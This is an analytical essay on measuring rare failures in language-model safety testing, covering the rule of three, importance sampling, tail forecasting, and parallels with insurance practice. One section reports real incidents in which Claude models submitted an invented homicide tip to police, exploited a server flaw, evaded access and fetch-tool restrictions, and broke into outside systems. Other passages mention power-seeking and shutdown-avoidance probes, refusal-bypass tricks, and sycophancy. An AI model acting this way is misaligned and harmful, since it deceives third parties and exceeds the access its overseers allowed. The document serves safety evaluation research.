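Results for individual test items can reveal a failure that an average hides, but not one that never happened during the test. Either the test had no prompt that can trigger the failure, or it had one and the model happened to answer well every time.

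### The rule of three

A clean test does limit how common failures can be. Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, we set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

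*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* test runs without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 sets of *n* runs would be free of failures.

The table applies the rule to a model that people use 10 million times a day.

| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per day at that rate |
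|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

These figures are upper limits, so after 1,000 clean runs the true number could be anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures a day. The rule also does not account for how severe each failure is.

Ten million uses a day is not unusually high. Jones, Tong and colleagues write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure rate of one in a million would produce 1,000 failures a day at a billion daily queries.

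The rule assumes that each run is an independent draw from all the ways people use the model. Running 100 prompts ten times each also gives 1,000 runs. But if the model always fails certain prompts and never fails the rest, like model B earlier, the repeats add no information and the limit is 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent. The limit also applies only to the test as a whole. If 50 of the 1,000 runs belong to one category, the limit for that category is about 6 percent.

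The grader must also detect every failure. If it catches only three in four, the limit after 1,000 clean runs rises to 0.4 percent. The developer must also leave the model and its settings unchanged after the test.

The most important assumption is that the test inputs resemble real use. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, 1 percent of them are in languages that the test leaves out, and the model fails half of those. It then fails 50,000 times a day, no matter how many tests it passes in other languages.

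### Running the same prompts again

Safety tests usually collect one or a few answers per prompt, but Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 per prompt in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five small open models trained to refuse such requests. The requests were plain questions, with no tricks to get around that training. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful.

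| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | At least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in how the model chose its words as well as in the number of tries. For the single try, it always chose the most likely next word, while for the 10,000 it chose words partly at random.

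With this many answers, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, 63 percent of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. But only 17.9 percent of Olmo's requests had a flagged answer, so if the judge makes mistakes equally often on every model, they can account for at most about that share of requests in each row. Most of the increase for the Llama and Qwen models must then be real.

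Taking more samples per request can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request the order reversed.

Few evaluators can run every prompt 10,000 times, so they have to decide which prompts to run again. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested a way to choose. They began with five runs of each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. A prompt that passes all five runs could still have a failure probability as high as 45 percent. (The approximation 3/*n* would give 60 percent, but it works only for small probabilities.) They then ran every prompt 150 times in a separate test to find out what the five runs had missed.

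| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate over 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate over 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

The overall failure rate was already accurate after five runs of each prompt, but with further runs the number of prompts known to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Publishing all 28,470 results from Qwen's first round would not have revealed the other 790 failing prompts, because each had passed all five of its runs.

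Broadwater and Broadwater used the results of the first round to train a program to predict a prompt's chance of failure from its wording and meaning. To choose prompts for more runs, they used the program to rank those that had not failed yet. For Qwen, the top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4 percent of the hidden failures, compared with the 10 percent expected from random choice. For Gemma, it contained 18.7 percent. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed did nearly as well.

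An evaluator can therefore find about a quarter of Qwen's hidden failures with a tenth of the additional runs, but would miss the rest. The method also looks for failures that resemble known ones, so a prompt that triggers a new kind of failure could rank near the bottom.

Some of the hidden failures may not be real, because one false alarm from the AI judge in 150 runs is enough to put a prompt on the list. One of the researchers graded 200 responses by hand and agreed with the judge on 80 percent of them. The judge caught 76 percent of the failures, and about a fifth of the responses it flagged were acceptable.

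### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues developed a cheaper way to estimate a prompt's failure probability. They used importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. Instead of waiting for the model to give a harmful answer, they sampled from a modified copy that gives such answers more often, and then corrected for the change. Each harmful answer gets a weight:

weight = probability of the answer from the original model ÷ its probability from the modified copy

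Harmless answers count as zero. The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights divided by the number of samples.

Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, and the modified copy gives it 1 time in 10. The answer's weight is the ratio of these probabilities, 0.001. In 500 samples from the copy, the answer appears about 50 times, so the weights add up to about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, the original model's probability of giving the answer. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, there would be a 95 percent chance that none contained the answer.

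The evaluator needs the probabilities that both models assign to each word of an answer. Developers have these for their own models, and anyone can calculate them for an open model, but an outsider who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use the method this way.

In tests on the 313 StrongREJECT requests, the estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also used the method to estimate how often models make things up or flatter the user.

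The estimate is right on average, as long as the modified copy can give every harmful answer that the original can. But if the copy almost never gives one type of harmful answer, most estimates will leave that type out and be too low. Angell and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping the copy close to the original. If a model's probability of failing on a prompt were one in a million, 10,000 ordinary samples would have a 99 percent chance of containing no failures, so their comparison with ordinary sampling can't confirm that the method works for events this rare.

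A precise estimate for one prompt may not apply to the same question in different words. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, even when the rewording was not meant to get around the model's training. An evaluator therefore needs to estimate the risk from prompts outside the test as well.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

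Jones and colleagues forecast this risk from the test prompts with the highest failure probabilities. Most prompts have a tiny chance of causing the failure, and a few have a much larger one. The researchers found that as people send more prompts, the highest failure probability among them tends to rise in a fairly regular way.

Let *P*(*n*) be the failure probability that only 1 prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. For large *n*, the forecast uses

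−log *P*(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*^(−*d*)

where *C* and *d* are constants. The evaluator estimates them from the ten test prompts with the highest failure probabilities, then puts in a larger *n*. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

In an invented example, suppose *d* is about 0.3. Each tenfold increase in *n* then halves the number of zeros in the odds.

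| Prompts | Failure probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

An evaluator with 1,000 test prompts could measure the first two rows and forecast the other two. Even the worst test prompt would look safe after hundreds of runs, but a set of 100,000 prompts would probably include one that fails in about one run in ten.

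Sampling can't measure a probability of 1 in 100 million in any reasonable time. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead picked one harmful sentence and calculated its probability from the model's word probabilities. This is fast, but it leaves out every other wording that gives the same information.

They tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-generated queries for each. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

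The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, the other 28 percent must have missed by a geometric average factor of at least 3,000. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because the developer may release a model that isn't safe enough.

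Jones and colleagues also predicted the share of queries with a failure probability above some threshold, such as 50 percent, when such queries were so rare that the test probably included none. The predictions were off by a factor of six or seven on average, compared with more than 2,000 for the simpler method.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's failure probability would exceed 50 percent. Another experiment used 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model) and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But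 a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

The worst prompt is only part of the risk. If each prompt produces one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

where each *p* is one prompt's failure probability. With 100,000 prompts that each fail 1 time in 10,000, a failure is almost certain, although no single prompt is especially risky. Jones and colleagues saw this in their own data. A developer who fixed only the worst prompts would not remove this kind of risk.

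Jones and colleagues tested increases of up to about a thousandfold in the number of queries. Going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. They think the method would extend that far, but checking would require generating an enormous number of queries. They also assumed that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. This assumption will often fail, because people who want a harmful answer will change their approach after a refusal, and businesses find new uses for a model.

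Importance sampling can improve the forecasts by replacing the fixed sentence with a judge's verdict on full answers. Angell and colleagues tried this and report that it accurately predicted average and worst-case harm on queries outside the test.

### Severity under a reference distribution

Developers also look for rare failures through red teaming, in which people or programs search for prompts that make a model fail. This can find failures that a random test would almost never include, but it doesn't measure how often they occur. As Jones and colleagues note, a search may find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss common ones by trying the wrong prompts.

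Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, combined a search with a running probability calculation to estimate the chance that a prompt drawn from a fixed random source gets a response at least as severe as a chosen threshold. This chance is called the exceedance probability. SHARP's tail measure instead fixes the share of prompts and averages their severity.

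The calculation works in stages:

1. Draw random prompts from the source, run the model on each and score how severe the response is.
2. Keep the prompts with the most severe responses, for example the top tenth.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts to get a full set again, rejecting any change that takes the severity below the cutoff.
4. Repeat until some of the responses reach the threshold.

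Each stage keeps only the more severe responses and multiplies the probability by the share kept. If the evaluator keeps a tenth of the responses in each of three stages, and 40 percent of the final set reaches the threshold, the probability of a response that severe is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 1 in 2,500. An evaluator who made 200 ordinary runs instead would have a 92 percent chance of seeing no such response.

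Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations for an estimate. The method doesn't need the models' word probabilities, so outsiders can use it. But the failures they measured were extremely long answers and, for the open models, endless repetition. These waste computing time and don't usually hurt anyone.

These failures also suit the method unusually well because an answer can be a little too long or far too long, which lets the program move toward the threshold in steps. With a failure that either happens or doesn't, the early stages would have nothing to rank.

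The prompts are also unlike real ones. The program turns random numbers into text by choosing the nearest words or word fragments in another language model's internal representation. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The results are useful for comparing models on the same prompt source, although the probabilities varied substantially between sources. Estimating how many failures customers will see requires realistic prompts. According to Eshra and colleagues, OpenAI has tested models on realistic simulated conversations, but that method loses accuracy when failures become rare enough.

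### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved homicide, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to make up tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, and one page had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description.

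The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying these instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs 72 days later, on September 28. Police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

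Anthropic published the case two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other actions by Claude models during tests and internal work. In some cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. In others, it used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching webpages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

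Anthropic had a record of the false tip from the day it happened, but a summary score would probably not have revealed it. If the score measured how often the model completed its tasks, submitting the form would have counted as a success, so publishing the score for every run wouldn't have helped either. Someone had to read the log or use a program to search it for this kind of behavior.

A score for harmful submissions to real websites could have recorded the failure, but only if someone had thought to define that score beforehand. Even then, one case in 100,000 runs would appear as 0.0 percent in a table with one decimal place. A count of severe incidents, with a link to each log, would have been much more useful. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a test of 1,000 runs would have had only a 1 percent chance of including a case.

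The estimation methods above have the same limitation, because each needs a rule that recognizes the failure. Once Anthropic knew about the tip, it could have rerun the task on an offline copy of the page to estimate how often the model fails on that one page. Estimating a failure rate for customers would require tasks like theirs, and few customers ask a model to invent something to do on a random website.

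Searching the logs can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, the company came across some transcripts with internet access that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident, from January.

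Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Any rate calculated from these searches depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Three incidents in 141,000 is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. All four break-ins happened in cybersecurity tests that accidentally had internet access, and neither rate measures the chance of a break-in under that condition. An evaluator who reported the second rate instead of the first would make the problem look about 2,500 times rarer for the same model.

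By the time it published the October report, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. This prevents further false tips during tests, but it also makes the tests less like real use, since many customers run Claude with internet access. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave for them.

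## Whether grouping hides AI failures as it hides insurance losses

A category score can hide severe AI failures from the people who rely on it if four things are true:

1. The prompts in the category differ in how often the model fails on them, or in how much harm the failures do.
2. The reported figure would be the same without those differences.
3. The right decision would not be the same.
4. The people who use the figure can't check it against the ungrouped results.

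The same conditions explain when model points mislead an insurer. In the earlier example with five annuities, policy E's guarantee cost 60 percent of its account, but merging E into policy D barely changed the total. Setting a reserve required only the total, so the third condition was not met and the merge was harmless. But the merge would have hidden E's 60 percent cost, the most important fact for deciding whether to keep selling that guarantee.

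This argument is new, and the evidence for it comes from separate studies of insurance and AI testing.

### Do the prompts really differ?

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, and sorted the requests into topics by keyword. Copyright requests, such as asking for a protected passage, were 13 percent of the total and got full compliance 45.9 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, the model Larsen studied most closely, complied fully 5.9 percent of the time across all topics. If both figures describe the same responses, copyright requests account for almost all of Llama's full compliance.

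Someone who saw only the 5.9 percent average might think the model would help with one in 17 bomb or hacking requests. An average can make a model look better or worse on dangerous requests than it is, and this one probably made the model look worse.

We can be more confident that there is a gap between copyright, at 46 percent, and the overall rate of 6 percent than that the gap is this large, because grading errors could account for some of it. Two AI judges agreed on only 89.1 percent of the responses that both had labeled, and Larsen traced some apparent changes in the models' answers to the judge alone. Random errors spread evenly over the prompts couldn't produce such a gap, but a judge that was unusually strict about copyright could.

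### Can a better figure show the difference?

An evaluator can replace the plain average with a score that gives severe failures more weight or covers only the worst prompts, as SHARP did with the insurers' tail measure. Whether the second condition holds therefore depends on which figure the evaluator chooses, not on grouping alone.

Any single figure still contains a judgment about which errors matter. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about scores that combine two errors, refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones. Suppose a test has 90 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones. A model that answers everything scores 90 percent, and a model that refuses everything scores 10 percent. If the test instead has 10 harmless requests and 90 harmful ones, the scores are reversed. The paper recommends reporting each type of result separately before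 combining any and, if the evaluator has repeated the test, adding a summary of the most harmful results.

Severity weights don't remove the problem. If one lethal answer counts as much as 100 rude ones, a model that gives one more lethal answer and 100 fewer rude ones gets the same score.

The failure rate also depends on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran the same prompts 100 times at several temperatures. The failure rate rose from about 5.5 percent at temperature 0 to 7.6 percent at temperature 1. Safety benchmarks often use temperature 0, but customers may use a higher setting.

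### Does the decision depend on it?

Grouping AI test results often doesn't hide failures in a way that matters. The average is enough for a researcher who wants to know whether a training method helps on the whole, or for an insurer that expects many small claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers use evaluation scores to help price cover for AI agents, since there is little claims history. If a shop's chatbot sometimes misstates the refund policy and each mistake costs about $50, the expected cost is the number of conversations times the failure rate times $50, no matter which prompts cause the mistakes.

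The average is not enough when one failure can do more damage than thousands of others. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that when losses have a long tail, researchers should measure the tail itself. It points out that nuclear regulators require several layers of protection and regular checks of the assumptions behind a plant's safety case, rather than judging the plant by its expected outcome.

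People also use figures for decisions they weren't designed to support. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that benchmark scores can become the de facto justification for deploying a system. A refusal rate that is good enough for comparing two training runs may become the main evidence that a model is safe to release.

### Can anyone check?

Grouping can hide failures from customers, regulators and insurers, because they rely on the published figure and most of them can't see the results behind it. It may hide nothing from the developer, which makes the release decision and usually has the result for every prompt.

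An insurer's investors can't see every policy either, but a US life insurer has to show that its grouping doesn't make the reserve materially too low. A developer that publishes a refusal rate usually doesn't have to show anything comparable.

Publishing item results would let them check, but only for failures that the test had recorded.

### The AI method closest to a model point

Most category scores differ from model points because evaluators run every prompt before averaging, so the average loses only the spread of the results. The closest match to model points is a benchmark cut down to a few representative prompts, each weighted by the size of its group, as in Anchor Points.

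This kind of grouping can also bias the total. Ling and colleagues compared Anchor Points with plain random samples on 44 text benchmarks. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Share of items kept | Random sample | Anchor Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.37 | 7.68 |
| 10% | 3.17 | 6.78 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 4.72 |

Random error shrinks as the sample grows. Anchor Points was still off by almost 5 points with half the items, so much of its error is probably bias.

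Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied several shortcuts, including a simplified Anchor Points, to six safety benchmarks. One was AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories. Their best method chooses each prompt based on the model's earlier answers. It needed only six prompts per model to rank ten new models in nearly the same order as the full test (rank correlation 0.91).

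That greatly reduces the testing needed to rank models. But six prompts can represent at most six of the 314 categories, which leaves at least 308 untested. A model could have a severe weakness in any of those and still keep its rank.

The researchers also built fixed short tests that use the same prompts for every model. They first dropped prompts on which the models' results had a variance of 0.01 or less. With 82 models and pass-or-fail scores, a single disagreement gives a variance of about 0.012, so this rule removes only prompts on which every model did the same thing. These prompts don't help to rank the models already tested. But if every earlier model refused to explain how to make a nerve agent, the short test would leave out that request and fail to detect a new model that answered it. An insurer would make the same mistake if it deleted every policy whose guarantee cost nothing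 in the calibration scenarios.

Spagliardi and colleagues also reduced graded severity judgments to "safe" or "unsafe", which they list as a limitation. Their short tests can therefore hide a rare severe failure by leaving out the prompt that triggers it or by counting it the same as a mild one.

### A list of policies and a sample of prompts

An insurer has a record of every policy it has sold, so it can check its model points by valuing all the policies and measuring the error. An AI evaluator has no list of every request that people will send, so even running every prompt in a benchmark tests only a sample of those requests.

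*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends comparing failure rates in tests with those in real use, and adding an explicit safety margin when predicting one from the other. The paper lists 37 such practices. By its count, AIR-Bench 2024 fully follows 7 and partly follows 15.

In this respect, prompts are more like economic scenarios than like policies. An insurer can't list every possible future market either, and its 1,000 scenarios may not include anything like the next crash. Prompts differ from market scenarios, though, in that people who want to misuse a model search for the ones that work, so a severe failure that is very rare among ordinary requests may not stay rare once someone has found it.

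### Good answers don't pay for bad ones

If a customer dies a year after buying life insurance, the insurer can still pay the family the full benefit by using premiums from thousands of customers who lived. Chatbot answers can't be pooled this way. If a chatbot tells someone to take a lethal dose of a drug, 10,000 correct answers to other people don't reduce the harm to that person.

It is still reasonable to count the benefits to those other people. A medical chatbot that prevented 100 deaths and caused one might well be worth using. But that argument requires estimates of both numbers, and an accuracy rate measures neither. A regulator who decides the benefits justify the harm should also see the two figures separately, for the same reason investors see an insurer's loss-making contracts separately from its profitable ones.

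### When one flaw reaches every user

Pooling also requires losses to be largely independent. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They judged the main types of threat by six conditions for a risk to be insurable:

- The loss happens by chance.
- Insurers can estimate its probability and size.
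- Losses to different customers are independent.
- The largest possible loss has a limit.
- Customers can afford a premium that covers the risk.
- The customer doesn't cause the loss deliberately.

Hallucination, in which a model makes something up, met all six conditions. Dependence on a few foundation models, the large general models that other companies build products on, failed the conditions on independence, size and affordability. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 80 percent of deployments rely on three providers.

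Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million because of its AI system. The losses might be independent, or they might all come from one flaw in a model that every company uses.

| | Independent losses | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Mean total cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| CTE 99 | about $19 million | $1 billion |

If the insurer charges each company $10,000, it collects enough to cover the average loss in both cases. With the shared flaw, it owes $1 billion in one year out of 100 and goes bankrupt unless it has other capital. Measuring the 1 percent more precisely wouldn't prevent this. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) likewise found, with a simulated portfolio, that better information about the risk doesn't make a premium sufficient if it leaves out tail capital and shared shocks.

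*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats the failures of agents built on the same model as almost perfectly correlated. It therefore adds up their worst-case losses without reducing the total for diversification. In the example, each of the 1,000 companies has a CTE 99 of $1 million, which gives the $1 billion total in the table.

This is too pessimistic for failures that come from the randomness in each run. If an unchanged model gives a bad answer in 1 run out of 10,000, and a million users each ask once, about 100 will get a bad answer. The number will rarely be far from 100, because each user gets a separate run even though they all share the same failure probability. This is probably why Leung and colleagues can treat most hallucinations as independent.

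Many users experience AI failures together when something changes the probability of failure for all of them. In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable and reversed the change a week later, after many people found the model sycophantic. Trout and colleagues give this as an example of how a provider's decision can affect every product built on its model. A refusal rate measured before such an update may be accurate but a poor guide to the rate afterwards, just as an insurer's total cost in one scenario may be a poor guide to its cost in another.

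Buying from several vendors may not help much. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that their products can share an underlying model and its errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied language-model agents in financial markets and concluded that correlated failures come mainly from assumptions the models share, which even using different models from more providers doesn't address. It notes that real market conditions could weaken or strengthen the effect.

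There are also reasons to expect less correlation. Trout and colleagues note that each provider offers several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most developers of AI applications keep a backup from another provider. Attacks that could affect nearly all AI agents have so far been demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss. A shared model can also make repairs faster, because one fix can reach everyone who adopts the new version. The mechanism for correlated failure is clear, but there is little evidence yet about how large the losses would be, and Leung and colleagues had no claims data.

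### Applying the safeguards to a refusal rate

Suppose a developer tests the old and new versions of a model on 1,000 requests for help with weapons, running each request once. The refusal rate rises from 97.1 to 98.2 percent. The table shows the requests that the model answered, which count as failures.

| Segment | Prompts | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms and knives | 900 | 27 | 12 |
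| Explosives | 80 | 2 | 5 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **29** | **18** |

Using segments, the first safeguard, already makes the result look less reassuring. Freedman and Reynolds recommend putting policies in separate segments when the measured results don't distinguish them well enough. A pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish a failure involving a nerve agent from one involving a knife, so the developer should separate the two in advance.

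Segmenting takes more work in AI testing than in insurance, because 20 prompts are only a tiny sample, while 20 policies contain everything the insurer needs to know about those 20 customers. The difference between no failures and one in 20 prompts could easily be chance, and even no failures would be consistent with a failure rate of 14 percent. So the developer writes another 280 requests about chemical and biological weapons, for a total of 300.

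Next, the developer can calibrate on bad cases. An actuary does this with a falling market, and the developer can do it by rewording the requests with known tricks for getting around refusals. If five rewordings of each request produce 45 failures in 1,500 attempts, and 40 of the failures involve the same trick, the developer knows to address that trick first.

This safeguard helps the developer find weaknesses, but the 3 percent failure rate in this test doesn't estimate how often they will matter in real use. An insurer can run its model points through a full set of scenarios in which crashes are about as common as it expects them to be. But nobody knows how many users will try the trick, and the number could rise suddenly if someone posts it online.

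The third safeguard is to check the tail more fully. The developer runs the 300 original requests 200 times each on both versions, which takes 60,000 runs per version. Doing the same for all 1,280 prompts would take 256,000. The old version fails 30 times, or in 0.05 percent of runs. The new one fails 240 times, or in 0.4 percent, and 90 of those failures are on the one request that it answered in the first test, which it answers 45 percent of the time.

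The refusal rate for the whole category went up, but the new version is eight times as likely to answer the most dangerous requests in the test. While an insurer can run every policy through its worst scenarios, the developer has checked only the 300 requests that someone thought to write.

The developer could also adopt a one-sided test, like the US test for life insurers, and refuse to release any version that fails on more than 0.1 percent of runs in the chemical and biological segment, even if it improves elsewhere. The old version would pass this test, but the new one would not.

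The old version would pass only for these 300 requests, though. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent for other requests of the same kind, the developer would need to test about 3,000 different ones without a failure. The limit is also harder to choose than in insurance. An insurer can compare any error with its reserve in dollars, but there is no agreed way to decide how many answers about firearms are as bad as one about nerve agents.

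A model can pass a one-sided test by refusing everything. This is a bigger problem than an oversized reserve, because the insurer still has the money, while a student whose ordinary chemistry question the model refuses gets no help. The developer therefore needs a second limit, such as refusing at most 5 percent of harmless chemistry questions.

Disclosing how results in different segments offset each other is the insurance practice that applies best to AI testing, and it requires no extra test runs. Alongside the improvement from 97.1 to 98.2 percent, the developer can report that failures fell by 15 for firearms and knives but rose by 3 for explosives and by 1 for chemical and biological weapons. The developer should choose the segments before seeing the results. Otherwise it could combine explosives with firearms and report an improvement across both.

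None of these safeguards deals with a failure that reaches many users at once. Suppose people send the model 10 million requests a day, and 1,000 of them are about chemical or biological weapons. If the model fails on 0.4 percent of those 1,000, it gives about four harmful answers a day. If an update or a new trick raises the rate to 50 percent, it gives 500 a day until the developer stops it.

An insurer holds capital so that it can pay claims after a market crash. An AI developer could use capital to compensate some of the victims of an AI failure, but it can't take back instructions for making a weapon, so it has to limit the number of harmful answers instead. Trout and colleagues suggest circuit breakers that slow down or isolate large groups of AI agents when they behave abnormally, much as stock exchanges halt trading. If the developer had a similar mechanism that detected the change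 and blocked these requests within an hour, the model would give about 21 harmful answers instead of 500.
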